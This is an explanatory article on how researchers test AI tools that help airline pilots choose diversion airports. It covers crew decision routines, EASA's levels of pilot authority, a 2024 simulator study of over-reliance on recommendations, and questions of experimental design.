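# Evaluating AI assistance tools with professional pilots: study design, relevant advice and pilot authority

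## Cockpit decisions and the AI tools built to help with them

A pilot-assistance tool is software that gives pilots information, warnings or advice during a flight and leaves the decision to them. Simple versions, such as the alarm that sounds when the ground is too close, have been in cockpits for decades. Newer ones use machine learning or a language model for less clearly defined problems, especially choosing where to land when the original plan no longer works. Pilots call landing somewhere other than the planned destination a diversion. To test whether these tools help, researchers usually put experienced pilots in a simulator, simulate a failure, and compare the decisions they make with and without the tool. Interpreting the results requires some knowledge of how crews make decisions.

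### How a crew decides to divert

An airliner normally has two pilots, a captain and a first officer. International rules give the captain final authority over the aircraft while in command. Air traffic controllers, the airline's dispatchers and the first officer can advise, but the captain is responsible for the decision.

The two pilots also divide the work into two roles. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the instruments and the other pilot, works the radio and reads the checklists. The captain and first officer can each take either role, and a captain may hand over the flying when something breaks to concentrate on the problem.

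Crew resource management trains pilots to use all the people and information available to them, which includes teaching captains to ask for input and first officers to speak up. It grew out of accidents in which someone on board had seen the danger. In December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, working on a landing-gear problem until the plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to change the captain's plan. NASA held a workshop on the subject the next year, and airlines based courses on it.

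Many airlines also teach a fixed routine for decisions. One of the best known is FOR-DEC, which came out of work at the German Aerospace Center, DLR, in the 1990s. The letters stand for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. An invented case shows how it runs. An airliner in cruise loses part of its hydraulics, and with it some of its braking. The runway at the destination is now too short. Three other airports are within reach:

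| Airport | Distance (nautical miles) | Fuel left on landing (tonnes) | Stopping margin (metres) | Crosswind (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 5.2 | 150 | 8 |
| B | 170 | 4.9 | 900 | 24 |
| C | 320 | 4.1 | 1,400 | 6 |

The stopping margin is the length of runway left ahead of the aircraft after it stops. Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz, engineers at DLR, report that pilots use all four measures, among other criteria, to compare alternate airports.

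The facts are the failure, the weather and the fuel. The options are A, B and C. Weighing risks and benefits is the hard part, because no airport is best in every respect. A is close, but touching down slightly too far along the runway would use up its margin. C has the best runway and the gentlest wind, but reaching it means almost half an hour more in the air with a damaged system. B is in between and has a crosswind that makes the landing harder. The hyphen in FOR-DEC marks a pause here, so that the crew finishes the comparison before choosing. Suppose the captain then decides on B. In the execution step, the pilot flying turns the aircraft while the pilot monitoring tells air traffic control and sets up the approach. The check comes last. If a new weather report puts the crosswind at B above the aircraft's limit, the crew goes back to the facts.

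Somebody has to assemble that table first, usually with the electronic flight bag. DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025) describes these devices as tablet computers that have replaced pilots' paper maps, manuals and checklists. Most or all of the information is available, but in different places. The weather is in one app, the runway length is in another, and the extra landing distance after a hydraulic failure comes from a performance calculation. According to DLR's *Hawkeye*, a project page for a tool of that name, crews short of time or information often settle for a nearby or familiar airport even when a better one exists. DLR, which is building the tool to fix this, gives no figure for how often it happens.

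### What the tools give the pilot

The lightest kind of help is a hint, which draws attention to a fact, such as a wet runway, without proposing a decision. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of diversion tools covered in the next section, describes a version that gives only hints. During normal flight, the software highlights noteworthy items on the display. When an emergency comes up, the pilot selects its type and the highlights change to suit. The software never ranks airports. In FOR-DEC terms, hints help the crew gather facts but leave the crew to weigh them. This version is a research prototype, and few systems now under development offer only hints.

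Most developers go further and build tools that recommend specific options or actions. Hawkeye, which DLR plans to develop until 2027, runs on the electronic flight bag and always displays the three airports it rates best. It scores each airport on up to 15 factors and weights them differently for a medical emergency, a technical fault or a need to land at once. Pilots can also have it score an airport they choose. The Intelligent Pilot Assistance System (IPAS), also from DLR, covers more of the flight. Ternus (2024), who designed and tested an interface for it, describes a function that monitors conditions along the route and at the destination, offers updates and recommendations, and identifies suitable alternates in advance. In June 2026, DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) still called IPAS a demonstrator.

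FOR-DEC AI, from the company Kairos Aeroespacial, is harder to classify. It follows the decision routine itself. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes it as a system to help crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, and quotes the company's line that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". In September 2026 it was one of ten finalists, out of 50 submissions, in a competition held by the European Union's aviation regulator. Kairos Aeroespacial says in a brochure addressed to investors that it validated the tool in its own Airbus A350 simulator.

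A language model can also answer questions from the aircraft's manuals. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a tool, built at Stanford University for the X-Plane flight simulator. It starts when a warning light or caution comes on or the pilot asks a question. The software collects the flight data and the aircraft's fault messages, then searches a database of short, overlapping passages from the manuals for the ten that best match the situation. It adds the runways and weather at nearby airports and passes everything to the language model, which writes a short reply. Language models sometimes invent facts, and the search is meant to make this less likely by supplying the right passages. The model may still misread them, or the search may fetch the wrong ones. LeRAAT also recommends where to divert, so it overlaps with the ranking tools.

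LeRAAT was a 2025 proof of concept tried with three professional pilots. It ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model now well behind the best, though its design allows a newer model to be used instead. Airbus has since moved in the same direction, signing an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* lists documentation and pilot assistance as the first target applications.

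The last kind of tool carries out actions itself while the pilot supervises. Autopilots have long done this, but they hold the heading and height that a pilot has set. The new idea is software that takes over some of the second pilot's work. The best-documented candidate is the Airborne Digital Assistant, AIR-DA, from Collins Aerospace and Boeing. According to DLR (2025), it follows the radio exchange with air traffic control and helps with clearances on the ground, decisions in cruise and preparing the arrival. DLR describes it as supporting these tasks, but does not describe it flying the aircraft or changing its settings. In November 2025 DLR had just finished a simulator study with 21 commercial pilots and was evaluating the data.

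A European project called DARWIN may be a closer fit. DLR's *DARWIN* reports that flight trials of an "Introductory Digital Co-Pilot" confirmed that it reduces workload. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European air traffic research partnership behind the project, says human pilots remain the ultimate decision-makers.

Both AIR-DA and DARWIN anticipate airliners with one pilot at the controls for part or all of a flight. In today's cockpit, a second person can catch a bad recommendation before anyone acts on it. A single pilot lacks that check, so test results from one arrangement cannot be assumed to hold for the other without further evidence.

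### Who decides and who acts

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a concept paper in 2024, as guidance and not law, that sorts AI systems by how much authority the human user keeps. Authority here means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The levels run from 1A to 3B. By September 2026, EASA (2026) had added a Level 0 below them for software that works in the background with no link to a decision.

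| Level | Who decides | Who acts | Authority left to the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software plays no part in the decision | Software only gathers and analyses data | Not affected |
| 1A | Pilot, with better information | Pilot | Full |
| 1B | Pilot, with help in choosing between options | Pilot | Full |
| 2A | Pilot, or software under the pilot's direction | Software, and the pilot can always step in | Full |
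| 2B | Software takes some decisions under supervision | Software, and the pilot can always step in | Partial |
| 3A | Software | Software, with a human who can override after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Software | Software | None |

By these definitions, a hint belongs to Level 1A and a ranked list of airports to Level 1B. A tool that sets up the aircraft for the approach after the pilot has chosen the runway is at Level 2A, because the software carries out the setup. EASA's example for Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the human and can renegotiate who does what. A system gets one fixed level, the highest it can reach with all its functions, so LeRAAT would count as 1B even on a flight where the pilot asked it only for the fuel endurance. EASA's guidance for Level 3 is still a draft, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, and its binding rules for the lower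 levels are still proposals.

The scale records what a system can do and what the pilot may do. It has no column for what pilots do in practice.

### Testing the software and testing the pilot with it

Developers can test a diversion tool without pilots by running it on several thousand situations, having experts judge the airport it ranks first in each, and counting the errors. This is worth doing because it finds rare errors that a few dozen pilots in a simulator would never encounter. But it measures only the software's performance, and passengers depend on what the crew does after reading the screen.

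Some arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the tool puts a good airport first in 90 cases out of 100, that crews on their own choose well in 85, and that crew and tool never go wrong in the same case. Then:

good decisions with the tool = 85 + rescues − losses

A rescue is a case where good advice turns a crew away from a bad choice, and a loss is one where bad advice turns a crew away from a good choice. The software is 90 percent accurate in every scenario, which allows at most 15 rescues and 10 losses. Crews who accept all the advice end up with 90 good decisions, while those who accept only the good advice reach 100. Crews who reject good advice when their own choice is bad, and follow bad advice when their own choice is good, end up with 75, compared with 85 without the tool.

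The best attainable result also depends on the assumption about which cases the tool gets wrong. If its ten mistakes all fall among the fifteen cases that crews get wrong, perhaps because both lack the same notice of a closed runway, the tool can correct only five crew errors and the best attainable result drops from 100 to 90. A tool that errs on cases pilots usually get right can add more than an equally accurate one that makes the same mistakes they do, provided the pilots notice its errors.

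Accuracy figures also rest on the assumption that the input is correct. In the recommending version of the *Beyond Recommendations* tool, the pilot picks the type of emergency before the tool shows any airports. A pilot who misdiagnoses the failure will get a sound ranking for the wrong problem. A test with correct inputs would not reveal that, or measure the time a crew spends reading and checking.

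Regulators and pilots' groups share the worry. EASA notes that operators may trust a system's output too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. It also wants more assurance work for systems that users rely on more, and the degree of reliance can be established only by observing those users. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) warns that depending too much on automation can lead pilots to neglect their own senses. These statements include no measurements, which have to come from studies of pilots designed to answer four questions.

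One criterion is whether the advice is relevant, meaning that it fits the present situation, is safe to follow, and bears on a decision the pilot still has to make. For the crew with the hydraulic failure, a list that ranked airport A first because it was nearest would not meet this criterion, because it would be unsafe to follow. Another criterion is whether the advice arrives early enough for the pilot to check it and act on it. Even a well-supported recommendation of airport B is useless once the aircraft has flown past B and is committed to C.

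Over-reliance means following or trusting the tool when the pilot had reason and opportunity to do better without it. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring advice that would have improved the decision. In the arithmetic above, over-reliance causes the losses and under-reliance causes the missed rescues. Counting how often pilots agreed with the tool cannot distinguish either from good judgement.

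A tool can reduce a pilot's effective authority without changing their formal authority. Formal authority is the legal and technical power to reject what the tool proposes, and it is easy to confirm from the design and the rules. Effective authority is how far the pilot's own judgement determines the decision in practice. Under EASA's definitions, a tool may show only some of the possible options and still count as Level 1B, where the pilot has full authority. A captain who is shown three airports and has very little time is free to choose a fourth, but must think of it without the tool's help.

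## A 2024 study of 32 airline pilots choosing where to divert

In November 2024, Zelun Tony Zhang, a researcher at the Munich institute fortiss, and six colleagues published an experiment in which 32 professional pilots chose diversion airports using four versions of the same tool. Their paper, *Beyond Recommendations*, compares software that recommends airports at the end of the decision, for the pilot to accept or reject, with software that helps earlier, while the pilot is still gathering information. In one scenario, the tool recommended an airport but did not account for the traffic heading there. Six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations chose that airport without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI.

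### Reasoning forward and backward

A pilot who reasons forward starts from the facts and works towards an airport, in the order that FOR-DEC prescribes, while one who reasons backward starts from a proposed airport and looks for anything against it. In the hydraulic failure example, if a tool recommends airport B, a pilot reasoning backward checks the fuel, stopping margin and crosswind at B and accepts B if they are within limits. This catches any flaw visible in the figures for B, but it works less well when the problem is something missing from the screen, because nothing prompts the pilot to look for it.

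In his doctoral dissertation, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) traces the idea to a paper he co-wrote in 2021. The paper argued that people who are given a recommendation have to review it as well as make the decision. For a complex decision, the review can take as much effort as the recommendation saves. He and other colleagues later showed eight professional pilots two clickable mock-ups, one that ranked airports and one that only gave hints. The pilots said they would not trust an AI blindly, but they also did not want to check every recommendation for errors. They liked the hints. The mock-ups could not show which design led to better decisions, so the 2024 experiment gave pilots working versions.

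### Four versions of one tool

Every version ran on a tablet beside the simulator and had a map, a table of the surrounding airports, and a box with the raw weather reports and notices for whichever airport the pilot selected. The table listed each airport's runway, weather, flying time and fuel left on arrival, and pilots could sort it by any column. The versions differed in what the software added and when.

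| Version | In normal flight | After the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Not available | Plain table, nearest airports first |
| Recommendations | Not available | Table ranked by the tool, up to three airports recommended, problems highlighted |
| Hints | Table with general problems highlighted | Highlights adjusted to the emergency, nearest airports first |
| Both | Same as hints | Same as recommendations |

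The highlights were yellow where an airport barely met a criterion and red where it failed one. A crosswind of 16 knots might be highlighted after an engine failure but not in normal flight. Pilots who received recommendations could also edit the criteria, such as the minimum fuel on landing, and see how the ranking changed.

The researchers compared the other three conditions with a baseline that had no AI advice. This baseline was already better than what most crews have today, because it put facts from several sources into one table. The experiment therefore measured what AI adds to a good display, which is a harder test than comparing the tool with today's cockpits.

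The "AI" involved no machine learning. The researchers wrote a scoring formula and tuned it by hand:

score of an airport = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a subscore for one criterion, such as fuel or crosswind, and each w is that criterion's weight. A subscore drops steeply when an airport misses the criterion and rises gently when it exceeds it, so a very long runway cannot easily make up for too little fuel. The researchers argue that, with so many criteria, a pilot cannot trace a ranking to its causes, just as with a neural network. The comparison seems fair for a tool that displays only a ranking and some colours. It is less clear that the results carry over to a language model, which can write a persuasive case for its choice or invent a fact.

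### The pilots and the simulator

Each pilot used only one version, with eight pilots per version, and all flew the same three scenarios in the same order. The researchers recruited participants through acquaintances, and pilots passed the invitation on to colleagues. Thirty were first officers and two were captains, one in the recommendations group and one in the hints group. Their median age was 31, and their median flight experience was 2,500 hours, with a range of 200 to 13,000. Half had made at most one real diversion, including ten who had never made one.

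The 32 pilots all came from four German airlines. Pilots who know each other and trained at the same few companies may well share habits. Almost none of the participants were captains, who have the final say on a diversion.

The simulator was the desktop program X-Plane 11 with a model of the Airbus A320, a sidestick, a throttle and copies of the panels that control the autopilot and the flight computer. Pilots lacked some of their usual maps and performance calculators. They also flew alone, so no colleague could question a bad choice. The researchers say that scheduling pairs would have shrunk the sample considerably or made the study impossible. Paul and colleagues gave a similar reason for testing DLR's airport assistant on single pilots.

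Each scenario began a couple of minutes before something went wrong, and an on-screen message then announced the problem. The pilots thought aloud as they worked and finished by naming an airport to divert to. They did not fly there, so the scenarios left out the last two steps of FOR-DEC, execution and check. On a real flight, a pilot who learned on the way that the airport was full would have a chance to change plan, which the pilots in the study did not have.

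Before the pilots started, the researchers told them that the AI used only the information shown in the table, and encouraged them to consider anything they would on a real flight. Each pilot received €150 for the session, which lasted about 90 minutes and ended with an interview.

### An engine failure and a heart attack

Because most diversions have no single right answer, the researchers began by discussing outlines of the scenarios with a focus group of four other pilots (one captain and three first officers) from the same airline.

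The researchers designed the first scenario to win the participants' trust. A flight from Geneva to London Heathrow loses an engine during the climb. High terrain makes a return to Geneva awkward, and they added a moderately strong crosswind there to make it even less attractive. The tool recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a major hub with excellent facilities, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it.

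The second scenario was meant to test how pilots treat advice they dislike. A passenger has a suspected heart attack on a flight from Tenerife to Munich, over open sea halfway to the European mainland. The tool recommended Casablanca in Morocco, the nearest airport. The researchers worried that the choice would be too easy and considered inventing a nationwide healthcare strike in Morocco. They decided they didn't need one after the focus group rejected Casablanca. Its members said they would fly to Faro in Portugal or back to Tenerife, whichever was faster, because they expected better treatment for the patient and an easier onward flight if they stayed in Europe.

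In the experiment, 31 of the 32 participants chose Casablanca. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro, for the same reasons as the focus group, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer and the passenger could not wait. Some who had flown in the region said that reluctance to land in Africa was common among their colleagues and unjustified in this case.

The tool's advice does not explain the reversal, because seven of the eight baseline pilots chose Casablanca without seeing a recommendation. A more likely reason is that the focus group discussed an outline, while the participants had a scenario with a sick passenger and a table of flying times. Four pilots from one airline are also a small group for predicting what 32 others will do.

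In both scenarios, almost every baseline pilot chose the recommended airport unaided, so the experiment could show that the tool made choices worse but had little chance of showing that it made them better. No group rejected the advice it received.

### The closed airport

The third scenario produced the study's main result. A power failure closes Hamburg airport about an hour before a flight from Sharm El Sheikh is due to land there. The tool ranked Hanover first, which is the usual alternate and has good ground connections to Hamburg. But the tool took no account of traffic. Every other aircraft bound for Hamburg also needs somewhere to land, and Hanover had filled up during a similar closure experienced by a pilot in Zhang's earlier mock-up study. This is a planted error, a flaw that researchers build into a tool's advice to see whether pilots notice it.

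The focus group had mentioned the traffic unprompted and considered Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig sound choices. The researchers gave those airports slightly worse but workable weather, so that Hanover would look better at first glance. They also told any pilot who asked that the airline preferred Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf. The tool ranked Düsseldorf third and did not recommend Berlin.

If a pilot asked air traffic control about congestion, or thought of it and expected to get in anyway, the researchers replied that Hanover was already running out of capacity. Everyone who still chose Hanover had therefore never considered the traffic, and the researchers counted those pilots as over-reliant. These are the choices in all three scenarios:

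| Scenario and airport | Baseline | Recommendations | Hints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Engine failure** | | | | |
| Paris Charles de Gaulle (recommended) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Paris Orly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lyon | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Heart attack** | | | | |
| Casablanca (recommended) | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Faro | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Closed airport** | | | | |
| Hanover (recommended, traffic ignored) | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
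| Berlin | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Düsseldorf | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cologne | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Frankfurt | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers compared each AI version with the baseline. The rise from one pilot to six was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it would not have been significant at the usual 0.05 level if one fewer pilot had chosen Hanover. The rises with hints (p = 0.14) and with both (p = 0.28) were not significant.

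Seven baseline pilots avoided Hanover, but only five of them mentioned traffic. The other two preferred Berlin because it was closer, and so avoided the trap without noticing it. Five pilots named traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover with the baseline, two with recommendations, three with hints and five with both. By this count, the combined version did as well as the baseline, and hints alone did barely better than recommendations. The count is also an imperfect measure of whether pilots noticed the traffic, since a pilot already content with Berlin had no need to discuss Hanover.

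A second problem with the display was that the tool marked braking conditions in red at several airports with slightly wet runways, including Berlin. Baseline pilots, who saw the same information without the colour, dismissed it in a few words or did not mention it. Many of the others found the red hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe. "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good," said a pilot in the hints group, who had looked at Hanover for that reason. The scenario therefore combined missing traffic data with an exaggerated warning about the best alternative, and the results cannot separate their effects. For the hints group, which saw no recommendation of Hanover, the colour may have mattered more.

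### How the pilots used the advice

The researchers reviewed the recordings of all 96 decisions and noted which airports each pilot considered and how the pilot chose between them. The engine failure gave some support to their theory. All eight pilots with recommendations worked from the recommended airports. In the hints group, six came up with their own options, for instance by sorting the table or looking for a familiar airport, and three considered the first few in the list (a pilot could do both).

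The heart attack scenario showed how hints and recommendations can work together. Because the table was visible in normal flight, pilots could decide in advance where to go if something very urgent happened. Five pilots in the hints group and three in the combined group used such a plan. When the system recommended Casablanca, six of the eight pilots in the combined group treated it as confirmation of what they already had in mind. Only two did so in the group that had recommendations alone, where four pilots took the top airport and checked for reasons not to go there.

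The pilots easily lost the benefit of this preparation. Securing the failed engine took several minutes, during which the aircraft flew on and they had to reorient themselves. Before the Hamburg closure they had mostly prepared for an emergency that required landing quickly, but afterwards they had plenty of time and needed a convenient airport near Hamburg.

In that last scenario, all five pilots in the recommendations group who considered the recommended airports chose Hanover. Of the three who set the list aside, two thought of the traffic and chose another airport. This looks like backward reasoning. But six pilots in the combined group also considered the list, and at least three of them avoided Hanover. Forward reasoning may explain why the combined version did better, but the researchers could not tell from the recordings whether the two groups had reasoned differently.

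A few pilots edited the tool's criteria. They did so in five decisions, either because they disagreed with the criteria or because the tool had not recommended the airport they favoured. Those who then got their favourite recommended took this as confirmation, which is weak evidence when the pilot has just changed the criteria to produce it. One pilot couldn't get the tool to recommend their favourite and reconsidered the decision, which was arguably more useful. These counts depend on what pilots said aloud, so the real numbers may be higher.

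### Decision times

The clock started when a pilot opened the tool or switched it to emergency mode, and stopped when the pilot announced an airport. Any time spent studying the hints beforehand did not count.

After the engine failure, pilots with any version of the AI decided faster than the baseline group, by an average of 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 with hints and 119 with both. In the heart attack scenario, the group with both was 82 seconds faster than the group with only recommendations. The baseline pilots were about as fast as those with only recommendations or only hints, because under that much time pressure most pilots just checked the nearest airport, which is quick without AI. In the closed airport scenario, there were no significant differences. Pilots were in no hurry and compared their options at length whichever version they had.

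Recommendations did not save more time than hints, although the researchers had expected them to. In the first two scenarios, the recommendations group was slightly slower than the hints group, though not significantly. *Beyond Recommendations* attributes this to pilots using the time they had saved to review the advice.

The evidence for combining the two is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The 82-second advantage has a p-value of 0.073, which is significant only under the lenient limit of 0.1 that the researchers used alongside the usual 0.05. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. The 85-second gain from recommendations after the engine failure also isn't significant at the 0.05 limit.

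### What the pilots thought of the tool

For 30 of the 32 pilots, the greatest benefit was having so much information in one place. This included the baseline pilots, who had no AI. Several said the table closely resembled the one pilots at some airlines fill in by hand when working through FOR-DEC.

The pilots disagreed about recommendations. Seventeen found them helpful or suggested adding them to a version that lacked them, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Half of the participants never saw a recommendation during the experiment, so some of these opinions are about the idea rather than experience of using it. One opponent, who had used the combined version, described how quickly a pilot might think "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover". Supporters said that questioning the system is part of a pilot's job.

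Everyone accepted the hints, although seven pilots insisted that the highlights had to make sense. Half of the hints group chose Hanover, so the pilots' approval is a poor guide to safety.

When pilots wanted an explanation, it was usually about the figures. Seventeen asked what the tool took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve or whether the stopping margin allowed for the failure. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. Some pilots suggested that the software hold back its recommendation until the pilot had decided. The captain in the hints group said he likewise avoids naming his preferred airport first, because the first officer would then simply agree.

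### Research since the experiment

Zhang has since extended the argument to generative AI. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) recommend software that helps with the hardest part of a task over software that delivers a finished answer. For diversions, the hardest part is gathering information. They draw on an investing experiment described in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts and Zhang, 2025). One language-model tool recommended funds to buy, while the other asked participants to write down their own plan and then commented on it. Participants using the second tool built slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades. The first tool took less mental effort and offered more new ideas, and participants were evenly divided over which they preferred. The result fits the theory, but investors choosing funds do not face a pilot's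 time pressure.

The dissertation also warns about short experiments. In an online study, 47 people identified professions from short biographies with an AI's help, and their over-reliance grew over 50 tasks, even among those who did the work in ten short sessions with breaks between them. The pilots in the 2024 study made only three decisions with a tool that was new to them, so their behaviour after a year of use could be quite different.

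*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a similar comparison in emergency medicine. Each participant worked through 12 cases narrated in a voiceover, some without AI, some with AI information, and some with information plus recommendations on blood transfusion and neurosurgery. Three of the 12 recommendations each participant received were deliberately wrong. The pilots had faced only one planted error, so an unusual feature of the Hanover scenario could sway the whole result. Spreading the errors over several cases reduces that risk.

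DLR has tested its own tools under more realistic conditions, but without comparing pilots with and without the tool. In *DLR Project NICo*, González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues (2025) had seven two-pilot crews fly a full-motion A320 simulator in a scenario where the wing flaps had jammed after take-off. Half of the 14 pilots were captains, and they averaged 14,740 flight hours. Both pilots in each crew had an app that ranked diversion airports. They liked it and reported very low workload, 7.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. No crew flew the scenario without the app, so the low workload may just reflect an easy scenario. Ternus tested a tool that, like the hints version, runs throughout normal flight. All 18 of her pilots had the tool, and the two groups differed in how much explanation it gave them.

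Other researchers are replacing hand-tuned formulas with models that learn from pilots. In *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*, Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov (2026) started from a survey in which 46 participants ranked three airports in each of 12 situations. They recombined the airports into 7,140 further situations and estimated the preferred airport in each from the most similar survey answers. Their best model picked that airport 86 percent of the time. This figure measures agreement with pilots' stated preferences, which may differ from what pilots do in the cockpit. A model trained on the answers of Zhang's focus group would have sent the heart attack patient to Faro or Tenerife.

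## Choosing the comparison, the scenarios and the simulator

Eleven of the 14 pilots who tried DLR's diversion app in a full-motion simulator said it helped them decide more quickly (DLR, 2025). They may be right, but all seven crews had the app, so the study has no decision times without it for comparison.

Schlichting and colleagues observed that pilots who followed the instructions of LeRAAT, Stanford's language-model tool, resolved the emergency faster than those who did not. But there were only three pilots, and they chose for themselves whether to follow the tool. A pilot who has already worked out what is wrong may both agree with the tool and act fast, so researchers may credit the tool with the pilot's own diagnosis. To avoid this, researchers need to assign pilots to fly with or without the tool, then include everyone who had it in its results, even those who ignored it.

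### Today's cockpit or the new display without AI

The baseline can be today's cockpit, with its manuals and separate apps, or the new display with the AI switched off. The choice greatly affects the result. Suppose pilots take 6 minutes to choose an airport with today's apps, 4 minutes with a new display that puts the facts in one table, and 3.5 minutes when AI advice is added to the table. Measured against today's apps, the tool saves 2.5 minutes. Two of those minutes come from the table, which an airline could have without the AI or the risk of a bad recommendation.

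This is why the 2024 diversion study gave its baseline group the same table as everyone else. Even that baseline was not quite neutral. *Beyond Recommendations* notes that the table listed the nearest airports first, and some pilots considered only the first few rows.

A comparison with today's cockpit is still useful to an airline that wants to know what the whole package would gain it. The comparison has its own bias, though, because pilots have used their current apps for years and the new tool for perhaps an hour. Researchers who can run three conditions can measure both the gain from the whole package and the AI's contribution to it. ENAC (2025), the French civil aviation university, describes such a test, in which air traffic controllers work with their existing features, with a new tool that uses expert rules, and with the new tool plus AI. If the controllers do better with the new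 tool but equally well with either version of it, the AI has added nothing.

In *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), eight pilots flew a virtual-reality task with a checklist alone, with guidance in a randomly chosen form, such as text or audio, and with guidance whose form and level of detail were chosen by a language model. Any prompt might help by drawing the pilot's attention to the next step, so only an advantage over random guidance can be attributed to the model's choices. For a diversion tool, the equivalent of random guidance might be a version that always recommends the three nearest airports.

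Researchers comparing two versions of a tool should ideally change one thing at a time. DLR (2025) tested two versions of a "teaming display" with 19 commercial pilots in June and July 2025. The display lists the tasks that are due and shows whether the pilot or the automation should do each one. In the less automated version, pilots had to approve every change in who did what, and they saw several options for decisions. In the more automated version, changes took effect without approval, and the display offered a single solution to accept or reject. If overall workload fell with one version, either difference could be the reason. Analysing the task changes and the decisions separately would help.

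The pilots flew four situations with and without the display. DLR's initial finding is that the display can support work in single-pilot cockpits, but DLR gives no figures for the display as a whole or for the two versions. No fuller results appear to have come out by December 2026.

### One version per pilot, or every version

In a between-pilot design, each pilot uses one version of the tool, and researchers compare the groups. In a within-pilot design, each pilot flies with and without the tool, and researchers compare that pilot's results in the two conditions.

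The main weakness of the between-pilot design is that pilots differ a lot. The European project SafeTeam, for example, has a tool that warns of unstable approaches. An approach is unstable if, for instance, the aircraft is too fast or too high when it comes within about 1,000 feet of the ground, and the crew should then normally abandon the landing and go around. In *Human-machine collaboration in destabilised approaches*, Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) asked pilots to rate their workload after every approach. The type of approach and the presence of the tool together explained about 7 percent of the variation in the ratings. Adding the identity of the pilot raised this to about 86 percent. These figures are rough and come from only four pilots, but if pilots differ that much, a few unusual people in a group of eight could easily hide a tool's effect or make one appear where there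 is none.

A within-pilot design removes these differences, so it needs fewer pilots, but researchers have to deal with learning and carry-over. Learning is the improvement from practice in the simulator, whichever version the pilot is using. Carry-over is what a pilot takes from one version into the next. For example, a pilot who has just seen a short stopping margin highlighted in red will probably look for it on the next flight, even without the highlighting.

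Researchers deal with learning by counterbalancing, which means varying the order so that practice helps every version equally. An invented example with two scenarios shows how it works. In scenario A, a hydraulic failure, a pilot without the tool takes 300 seconds to choose an airport. Scenario B, a closed destination, takes 60 seconds longer. Practice saves 40 seconds on whichever flight comes second, and the tool saves 30. Four groups of equal size fly as follows:

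| Group | First flight | Second flight | Apparent effect of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A without tool: 300 s | B with tool: 290 s | 10 s faster |
| 2 | A with tool: 270 s | B without tool: 320 s | 50 s faster |
| 3 | B without tool: 360 s | A with tool: 230 s | 130 s faster |
| 4 | B with tool: 330 s | A without tool: 260 s | 70 s slower |

No group gives the right answer by itself, because in each one the comparison also includes the difference between the scenarios and the effect of practice:

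apparent saving = 30 ± 60 ± 40

In group 3, pilots use the tool in the easier scenario and when they are more practised, and it seems to save 130 seconds. In group 4, they use it with neither advantage, and it seems to add 70 seconds. The scenario and practice effects are each added in two groups and subtracted in the other two, so they cancel out and the average is the true saving of 30 seconds.

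Groups 1 and 2 alone would also give 30 seconds. Groups 1 and 3 would give 70 seconds, because the tool always comes second. Groups 1 and 4 would make the tool look 30 seconds slower, because it always gets the harder scenario. Beller and colleagues used a computer script to randomize the order for each pilot. Random orders would balance out with hundreds of pilots, but they had only five, and a fixed list like the one in the table is safer with so few.

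Counterbalancing does not remove carry-over. Suppose that pilots who start with the tool learn what to look for, and so finish their next flight, without it, 20 seconds faster. The second flights of groups 2 and 4 then take 300 and 240 seconds, and the average saving across all four groups drops from 30 seconds to 20, so the pilots' learning makes the tool look less useful. Researchers can check for this by comparing only the first flights, which average 300 seconds with the tool and 330 without. But that comparison uses half the data and is between pilots, so differences between them can affect the result again.

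### Flying the same situation twice

DLR used a within-pilot design to test AIR-DA, the digital assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing. Between 29 September and 30 October 2025, 21 commercial pilots flew three situations in DLR's iSIM cockpit simulator, each once with the assistant and once without. DLR recorded the pilots' eye movements and their decisions about how to continue the flight, measured workload and awareness, and asked about trust. It also wanted to find out how much pilots need to know about the AI before they trust it.

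A pilot who flies the same scenario twice knows what is coming the second time and may have already decided what to do. Diversion decisions are especially prone to this because the pilot can choose the same airport again. DLR has not said in its public account in which order pilots flew the two runs, or whether it changed any details between them.

No detailed results are public. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, described the analysis as still under way. By August 2026, CORDIS had listed a validation report for the project's first "solution" (probably AIR-DA), but the entry has no figures.

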